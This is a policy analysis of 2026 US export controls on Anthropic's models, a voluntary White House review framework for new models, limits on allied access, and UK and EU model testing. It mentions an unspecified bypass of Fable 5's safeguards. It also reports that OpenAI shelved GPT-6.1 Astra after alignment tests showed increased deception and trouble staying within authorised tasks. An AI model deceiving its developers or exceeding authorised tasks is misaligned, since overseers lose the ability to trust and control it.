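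The US government withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. The detailed terms remain secret (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026).

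Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 shows the user a notice and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

In its announcement, Anthropic made promises beyond the three commitments Lutnick listed. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the models and their safeguards. It will also lend the testers technical staff and computing power, and show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them.

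Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would cover how much a bypass adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. If the scale had existed then, the government might still have disagreed with that score, but both sides would have had to argue over the same criteria.

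Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services first, and the company said the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms would follow as quickly as possible. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its foreign partners, although no licence requirement remained.

### The refusal to exempt allies

The order came three days before the G7 leaders met in Évian. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, spent the weekend seeking an exemption for his country. The United States rejected the request, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). A source told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and officials indicated that they would probably lift the restrictions for everyone or for no one. An administration official told the *New York Post* that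 exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

The official had a point, since a user in Britain could exploit a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards as easily as a user in Russia. However, an American user could do so just as easily, and the order allowed Americans to use the model. If the concern was foreign intelligence services, Britain was an odd country to refuse, since it shares much of its intelligence with the United States.

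*Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, by Rose, Rinke and Payne, reports that Lutnick talked with other delegations at the summit's opening dinner about a compromise that would give access to "trusted partners", which could have meant countries or companies. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, took up the idea with the other leaders and with Amodei, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models. When Lutnick approved the first list on 26 June, Anthropic described the organisations on it as American.

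The practical loss for allies was mostly in cybersecurity. Before the order, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos to scan their own systems for flaws, including organisations in health, communications, power and water. Governments also lost some ability to judge the models for themselves. Cutting off foreign access shuts out allied safety institutes, which weakens the evidence about what the models can do, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

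Macron warned that France would not buy American models if the supplier could "just flip the switch" overnight. That threat would be hard to carry out soon, because Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, according to an estimate by Clemens Fuest, head of the German economic institute ifo. Still, the order gave governments a reason to spend on alternatives, and Kanishka Narayan, then Britain's AI minister, cited it as evidence that his country needed more AI capability of its own. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argued that the order conflicted with the administration's plan to export complete packages of American AI, since buyers would have little reason to rely on a country that withheld its best models.

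### Foreign researchers and US agencies

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, who could not lawfully use Mythos 5 until 26 June or Fable 5 until 30 June. American AI companies hire many researchers from abroad, so some of the people who knew the safeguards best may have been unable to help repair them by working directly with the model.

Foreign researchers at OpenAI or Google could keep using their employers' models, because Lutnick's letter named only Anthropic's. But the reasoning behind the letter could also apply to them. Mayer Brown noted that, on a broad reading, a company might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems, whether they work in the United States or elsewhere. A researcher from India could then be unable to work on a model she had helped build, even if she moved to the company's London office.

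Less is known about US agencies. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote that public agencies had come to rely on advanced AI, including for finding and fixing security flaws, but did not say which agencies had lost access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Defense Department probably lost little, because it had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and was looking for other providers. The order did not forbid American officials to use the models, so agencies that did use them lost access for the same reason as everyone else.

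### Did the order reduce misuse, and was it proportionate?

The shutdown stopped attackers from using Fable 5, but if Anthropic's tests were right, it would have prevented very little. The tests found that at least eight other models could give attackers the help described in the Amazon report, including a Chinese model over which Lutnick had no authority.

The better argument for the order is that someone might have found a worse bypass. By the third day after launch, outsiders had got past some of the safeguards on an unusually capable model, and Anthropic admits that no developer can make safeguards perfect. A cautious official might well have wanted a pause for that reason. If Sacks was right that Amodei refused to act, the order also led to a repair that a request had not.

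That argument applies to Fable 5 but is much weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations for defensive work. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from a water company looking for vulnerabilities in its own network. The suspicion of Chinese access would have been a better reason, if officials had evidence for it. The shutdown also fitted poorly with the aim of strengthening government systems, since Mythos 5 is meant for finding weaknesses in systems. The cybersecurity experts who signed the open letter, more than 170 by 19 June, similarly complained that defenders were losing their strongest tools while China's abilities advanced.

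Lutnick had milder options, such as suspending Fable 5 alone or setting a deadline of a few days for the repair. Limiting the ban to China, Russia and similar countries would have matched the risk he cited more closely, but it might have changed little, because Anthropic already bars access from within China.

The order also singled out one company, Anthropic. Anthropic warned that the same standard, if applied across the industry, would stop all frontier developers from releasing new models, and the House members asked whether the department had held every model to that standard. The motive remains uncertain. Some observers suspected retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but Sacks denied any connection. Axios (2026) reported that, a week after the order, Trump said he had come to see Anthropic as a national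 security threat but signalled that relations had since improved.

An 18-day worldwide shutdown looks disproportionate on the evidence that either side has made public. Secret evidence of Chinese access could change that judgement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### Was the legal basis sound?

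Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

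Both powers apply to goods, software and technology, and it is unclear how a finished AI model fits. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something else, such as a recipe for making a chip. Lutnick did not identify in his letter what Fable 5 was required to develop, produce or use. The Diffusion Rule had avoided part of this problem by controlling model weights instead. The government also had to treat use over the internet as an export, despite the three BIS opinions that suggest it is not one.

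The order's worldwide reach is the hardest part to defend. The military-intelligence provision covers particular countries, including China and Russia, and a nurse in Japan, for example, has no obvious connection with either. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fear, but found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person.

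The House members also asked whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the Act requires before it identifies a technology as emerging and, if not, what allowed it to skip them. The government could answer that the Act allows interim controls because some threats require an immediate response, but that would explain the order's speed better than its breadth.

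The digital rights group EFF also makes a free-speech argument, comparing the order with the controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s, when courts recognised computer code as a form of speech. The comparison seems to fit a developer that wants to publish its weights better than one that sells answers from its own servers.

Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, and because courts usually avoid ruling on orders that no longer apply, a court may never decide whether it was legal. The objections look stronger than the government's defence, especially for users in allied countries, but the government has not had to give up its interpretation of the law.

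### What remains after the withdrawal

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers have no part in the arrangement. A European company that depends on Fable 5 cannot find out exactly what Anthropic has promised, so it cannot tell when Anthropic is close to breaking a commitment.

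Ten days before the June order, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Yet when Fable 5 returned, Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should get the same approval before releasing a model, even though the executive order made review voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

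Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the research firm Gartner called the order the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and warned that it probably would not be the last. Gartner overlooked Italy, whose privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for several weeks in 2023. However, an order to an American developer can cut off users everywhere, while the Italian regulator could only block access within Italy.

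Spencer Fane advises companies to use their contracts to prepare for another suspension. An 18-day suspension is longer than the outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but shorter than the failures that usually let a customer cancel. A contract could specify who pays during such a gap, how soon the supplier must offer another model, and whether stricter safeguards count as a change to the service. It could also require the supplier to warn customers about any government order, although a supplier with 90 minutes to comply cannot give much warning.

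The government could make the next control easier to foresee. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified which technical features of a model cause concern, it could publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category in the export regulations for items that don't yet have a permanent one. Developers would then know the threshold before they released a model, and customers abroad could check whether a model was close to the threshold before building a product on it.

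## Who gets new models first: company lists and the US review framework

The June 2026 order cut customers off from models they were already using. More often, a company abroad never gets a new model, or gets it weeks after others do. Until 2026, developers alone made nearly all decisions about who got new models and when. The US government now takes part in some of these decisions, under a procedure it has not published.

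### Barred by ownership

Anthropic does not sell its models in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies used to get around this by opening accounts through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from an excluded country through their ownership, wherever they operate. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

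Anthropic's policy, read literally, treats Volvo as Chinese, as the Diffusion Rule would have done. If a Chinese company bought 51% of the Bengaluru firm from the earlier example, the firm would lose access to Claude even if its staff, servers and customers all stayed in India. It is unclear whether a smaller Chinese stake would count as control, because Anthropic gives majority ownership only as one example.

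Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally force companies to share data or help intelligence services, even when those companies operate through subsidiaries abroad. It also worried that such companies would use distillation to build competing models, so the policy protects its business as well as US security. A customer can at least check whether its ownership disqualifies it before building a product on Claude.

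Screening individual users is harder, as the June order showed. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data, presumably to comply with that order. If Anthropic develops a reliable nationality check, the government could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. Such an order would probably meet less resistance in the United States, so it could last longer.

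### Invitation lists for the strongest cyber models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, which it did not plan to sell to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system often chosen for its security, for 27 years. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic offered the model only for defensive work, through its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The project's eleven launch partners were all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

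It made sense to start with large software makers, because people everywhere use their products. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Kenya gets the fix with its next update. But such updates don't fix software that only the hospital uses, or a payment system that a central bank wrote for itself. The owners of these systems need access to a model like Mythos, or help from someone who has it.

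European organisations gained access at different times. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that an Anthropic executive said in mid-April that British financial institutions would get Mythos within a week. The European Union's institutions still had no agreement with Anthropic on 11 May, when OpenAI offered them its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* (2026). OpenAI had already given dozens of European companies access to GPT-5.5, including Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and the Spanish bank BBVA, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*.

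ENISA, which works on cybersecurity, was the first EU agency that Anthropic allowed to join Glasswing. The company told the European Commission of this decision at the end of May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in the US and abroad. They included Samsung and NATO, according to 9to5Mac (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*.

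According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose these members because a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. An electricity company that supplied all of Portugal would serve far fewer people than that. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools eventually, and it planned further expansions in the United States and abroad.

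The US government influenced the list before it had any formal role. In the spring, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One reported reason was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". In June, Anthropic added twice as many organisations, after what it called weeks of collaboration with the government and others. Neither side has publicly explained what changed.

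OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Companies apply to be partners through a form, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that OpenAI had added more partners, including IBM, Cisco and the British security company Sophos. Some members also got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer risky requests than OpenAI's general models. A small company abroad might therefore benefit from Daybreak by buying protection from a member, without using the model itself.

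In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak for essential services that have little money for security. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Daybreak for frontline defenders* that the scheme would start in the United States and expand to other countries later. But OpenAI intended to spend the money within six months, so little may be left by the time a hospital in Brazil or Poland can apply.

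Anthropic widened access somewhat in October. Qualifying security teams anywhere can now apply for one of three levels of access through its Cyber Verification Program. Existing Glasswing members move to one of these levels. Each level includes Anthropic's most capable models, and the company promises to add new ones as they appear. The programme is for security work, however, so it would not help the Bengaluru firm get a new model for answering bank customers.

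### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI.

In May, officials considered asking developers for new models 90 days before they became public, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) attributes the cancellation to phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The main public complaint was that the order would slow American developers in their race with China. Twelve days later, Trump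 signed a version that allowed 30 days instead of 90.

The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, with other officials, develop a classified benchmark. It tests how capable AI models are at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Developers can ask for a decision while they are still working on a model.
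3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Their early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. It also gives no one legal rights against the government, so a company that officials leave off a partner list cannot sue on the basis of the order.

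The 30-day period ends when trusted partners receive the model, and the order does not limit how long they can have it before everyone else. Suppose a developer gives a finished model to the government on 1 March and to its partners on 31 March. If the partners then have it to themselves for 60 days, the Bengaluru firm has to wait until 30 May, as long as it would have waited under the 90-day draft, which counted the days to public release.

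The order makes no provision for allied governments or foreign companies. Another part directs CISA to help certain organisations get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its examples are US rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A foreign organisation could still become a trusted partner, but the order gives it no way to apply.

The review is also narrow in scope. Its benchmark covers cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not count as covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader shift in US policy away from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, and towards security against attacks. According to the paper, a voluntary review could find dangers earlier, but it could miss models if developers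 stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the testers have too little time.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had already completed more than 40 assessments under voluntary agreements with developers. A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings while they implemented the order, according to Tillipman. Testing continued, but customers and governments abroad lost a public source of evidence about American models.

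### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to launch its GPT-5.6 models in late June, before the framework existed. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

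The models went to about 20 partners on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned to release them to everyone that day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for the previous month. If those previews included proper access to the model, officials had by then had it for roughly the 30 days that the order allows.

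It is not entirely clear who chose the partners. Axios reported that the government had to approve each customer, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement a long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. By then, customers outside the small group had waited 12 days longer than OpenAI had planned.

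Nine days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were taking over the choice of who gets new models first. One of them said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner selected to receive future releases. The government had just launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the executive order required, and CNBC reported that the White House would use it to decide which companies could have new models.

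A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This appears to conflict with OpenAI's public statement that it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The claim about future partner lists is less certain because it comes from anonymous sources. If it is right, a foreign company that wants early access now has to satisfy both the developer and the White House.

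### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration completed the framework in early August and showed it to selected AI companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), officials from several parts of the administration take part in the 30-day review, so no single office is responsible for the result. During the review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires it to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of everyone who uses it. These measures could reduce the risk of theft while more people than usual have copies of an unreleased model.

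Axios could not establish who would count as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could qualify. This was still unclear in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to British and European bodies that want to test a model before its release.

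RUSI contrasts this secrecy with the European Union, which can also demand access to models, but under a published law that sets out its powers. A company in India can read the EU's rules and work out how the law might delay a product, but it has to guess at the American framework from news reports.

### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the scheme is in effect a licensing system. He accepts that no single step created one, but in his view the government now sets the standards for new models, decides who can have them early and determines when companies can release them to the public.

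The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out Conner's full argument, and the June export controls are central to it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. Conner argues that OpenAI's consent was not really voluntary, because it had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

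Conner also worries about favouritism. Under secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other, or hold back a company's product while approving a rival's. He still wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the decision.

Critics on the right have reached a similar conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary preapproval system in practice. Tillipman expects much of the pressure to come from government purchasing. An agency could prefer suppliers that have put their models through the review, and later require the review for a contract. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the benchmark's secrecy is a further incentive,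 because a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by asking the government.

There is also a good case for the scheme. A model that can find flaws in every major operating system is useful to attackers as soon as it becomes public. If defenders get it a few weeks earlier, they can repair some of those flaws first, and users in other countries benefit from the repairs. Publishing the benchmark would also show attackers what the government was looking for and let developers train their models to get the desired score. Tillipman, who criticises the scheme, accepts that the tests themselves should be confidential.

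The order's defenders can also point out that it gives officials no power to stop a launch. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* advised clients that participating developers keep control over when they release a model. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, considered the approach light compared with binding EU rules but warned customers to expect delays. Foreign companies also had no say when Anthropic and OpenAI chose their partners on their own.

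Giving defenders a head start is a good reason for a short review, but it does not justify keeping the whole framework secret. The government could publish its deadlines, its criteria for choosing partners and a way to challenge a decision without revealing any test questions.

Whether the scheme amounts to licensing depends largely on what would happen to a developer that refused to take part, and none is known to have refused. Just Security expects courts to quickly block a compulsory permit system with no basis in statute. But that would protect only a developer willing to sue, and the largest developers may be reluctant to because they also want government contracts. Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 well. OpenAI wanted to launch the model, officials asked it to hold back, and the full launch went ahead once they were satisfied. Under an ordinary licensing law, however, OpenAI would have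 known what it had to prove, how long the decision could take and where it could appeal.

### Delays that the laboratories chose

Developers also held models back for their own reasons in autumn 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

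The government's cyber benchmark was not designed to find problems like these. A model can be deceptive without being unusually good at hacking, so customers still depend on the developer to notice such problems and be willing to delay the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that its stricter safety requirements are slowing releases. The company now reviews each model before its own staff can use it widely and again before release.

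Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He gave no end date. Because the pause applies to general release, selected organisations may still get new models, and being on one of Anthropic's lists may matter more than before. Amodei also delayed the main training run for the company's next model by at least six weeks, which could postpone later releases.

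*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report from November 2026, found that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, customers everywhere would lose access to the best models, while the developers could still use them to write code and do research. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An internal model can still misbehave on company computers, and fewer outsiders could examine it.

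### Why a customer abroad may not know the reason

An American developer might tell the Bengaluru firm that its next model will be available "after further testing" because the developer has found a fault, the NSA is examining the model, or officials have objected to some of the proposed partners. The firm could not tell from the message which reason applied. It cannot read the framework to see how long a review should take, and the developer may not be free to say that a review is under way.

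OpenAI said that the government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6, but another developer might prefer not to disclose such a request. Blaming officials could damage its relations with the government, which is both a regulator and a large customer, whereas citing safety makes it look responsible. Officials have similar reasons to describe a political decision as a security measure. Outsiders can do little to check these explanations, as the dispute over Mythos in the spring showed. One side reportedly blamed a shortage of computing power, and the other flatly denied it.

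A customer cannot reliably tell a safety delay from a political one by checking whether it affects everyone or only foreigners. In June, an order aimed at foreigners also shut out Americans, and most Americans could not use GPT-5.6 either. Many decisions also have mixed motives, as the several reasons officials gave for the June order suggest.

The reason for the wait still matters for planning. If a developer is repairing a fault, the firm can ask what has to improve and perhaps see test results afterwards. If officials are deciding who should have the model, the wait may depend on negotiations in Washington, where Trump's allies disagree. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks thought restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's AI strategy. A change in which advisers influence the president could therefore shorten or lengthen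 the wait, even if the model stays the same.

This uncertainty can also make people less safe. War on the Rocks argues that every unpredictable pause may push foreign developers and governments towards Chinese models, which are now cheap and close to the frontier. If customers see every delay as political, they will be less willing to wait while a developer fixes a real problem, and some may move to a model with weaker safeguards. A developer could reduce that risk by publishing the reason for each delay and the test results needed to end it. If the government requested the delay, the developer would probably need its consent to publish this information.

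## How Britain and the European Union test models they did not build

Customers abroad can do little to check how safe an American model is, so they depend partly on governments to find out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, tests models that developers agree to share. The European Union's AI Act allows EU officials to demand information about a model and access to it. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI or to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

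### What AISI gets from the laboratories

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has no legal right of access to any of them. It tests models before and after release, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings feed into its work with AI companies and other governments.

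The institute can get much more access than a paying customer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed some of the details in September 2025. Government researchers had received models at several stages of development, versions that were never public, early safeguards, data from Anthropic's classifiers, and internal security information. With classifier data, a tester can see how close a failed request came to succeeding and try again where the protection looks weak, while an attacker using the API may learn only that the request failed. Anthropic changed some of its defences because of what the researchers found.

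AISI also measures what models can do. In April 2026, it published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### How AISI lost early access and got it back

The June 2026 shutdown probably cut AISI off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else, because the order covered every foreign person and the United States refused to exempt Britain. AISI reported an incident involving Mythos 5 in July, so if it lost access to that model, it soon regained it. Ticong points out that Anthropic was then supplying Mythos 5 only to selected US organisations, so AISI had an exception.

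It had no such exception for the next version. The table shows how AISI's access changed over the year.

| Model | Date (2026) | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | White House asked the developers to wait for US tests |
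| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes |

The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to comparable US organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release tests of a model. The British government avoided criticising the company and pointed to its recent test of GPT-6 Astra.

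Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. A senior American official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

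This was a demand that the American review come first, not a permanent ban, so it could be consistent with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. But if AISI goes second, it may miss the chance to test. OpenAI and Anthropic had launched the three models on 22 September, two days before the Politico report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If a developer launches as soon as the American review ends, AISI has no time to test the model while its safeguards are still easy to change.

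Anthropic has not explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1. It may have been following the White House's wishes, as British officials suspected. Another possible reason is that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the July incident. The company said it was working with the US government to expand access to partners in other countries.

The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October *Telegraph* report that American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the administration. AISI later tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release.

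It is still unclear whether the US review framework stops laboratories from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments. Conner raised the question on 13 October, after the reported reversal. The White House can drop a request and still leave a restriction in the framework, or the framework may never have contained one. Outsiders cannot check because the text is unpublished. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that organisations on the left and right had asked the administration in September to release it. AISI's work on Mythos 5.2 suggests that laboratories can at least sometimes share unreleased models, but this may depend on permission that officials can withdraw.

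Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expected more exclusions. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called a British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious". The October reversal is only weak evidence against his forecast of more exclusions, because a single White House office had been able to interrupt the arrangement without changing any law.

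### What the EU can demand by law

The AI Act requires any company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU to document the model, wherever the company is based. The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computational operations has it. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the US Diffusion Rule, so it covers the leading American models. Their developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

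These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for enforcement. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply, but in December 2026 the Commission can use the following powers.

| Article of the AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information from the developer |
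| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an API or deeper technical means, including source code |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The office can evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the documents are not enough. It may also appoint independent experts to do so.

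It is unclear whether the AI Office has used any of these powers on a US laboratory. The Office can demand documents from a company without announcing it, and by December it had held these powers for only four months.

A legal right to access does not settle how much access is enough. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but, as RUSI points out, does not define the term. RUSI also found that laboratories are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. The AI Office may use a weakness that a company reveals as evidence for a fine, while AISI may help the company fix it.

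The Act also has a gap for the most restricted models, because its duties apply only if a developer places a model on the EU market. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so it could argue that the Act did not cover it. The AI Office would have a good reply, because Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells generally. The Office could ask about the shared model, but it might have more trouble obtaining Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards.

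### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The EU's most visible attempt to examine a Mythos model relied on negotiation. Anthropic agreed at the end of May to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing, but the agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

The export order explains the delay in the second half of June, when it stopped Anthropic from supplying Mythos 5 to any foreign body, but not the delay in July and August. European officials spent the summer without direct experience of the model, while selected American organisations were already using it to find flaws in their own systems.

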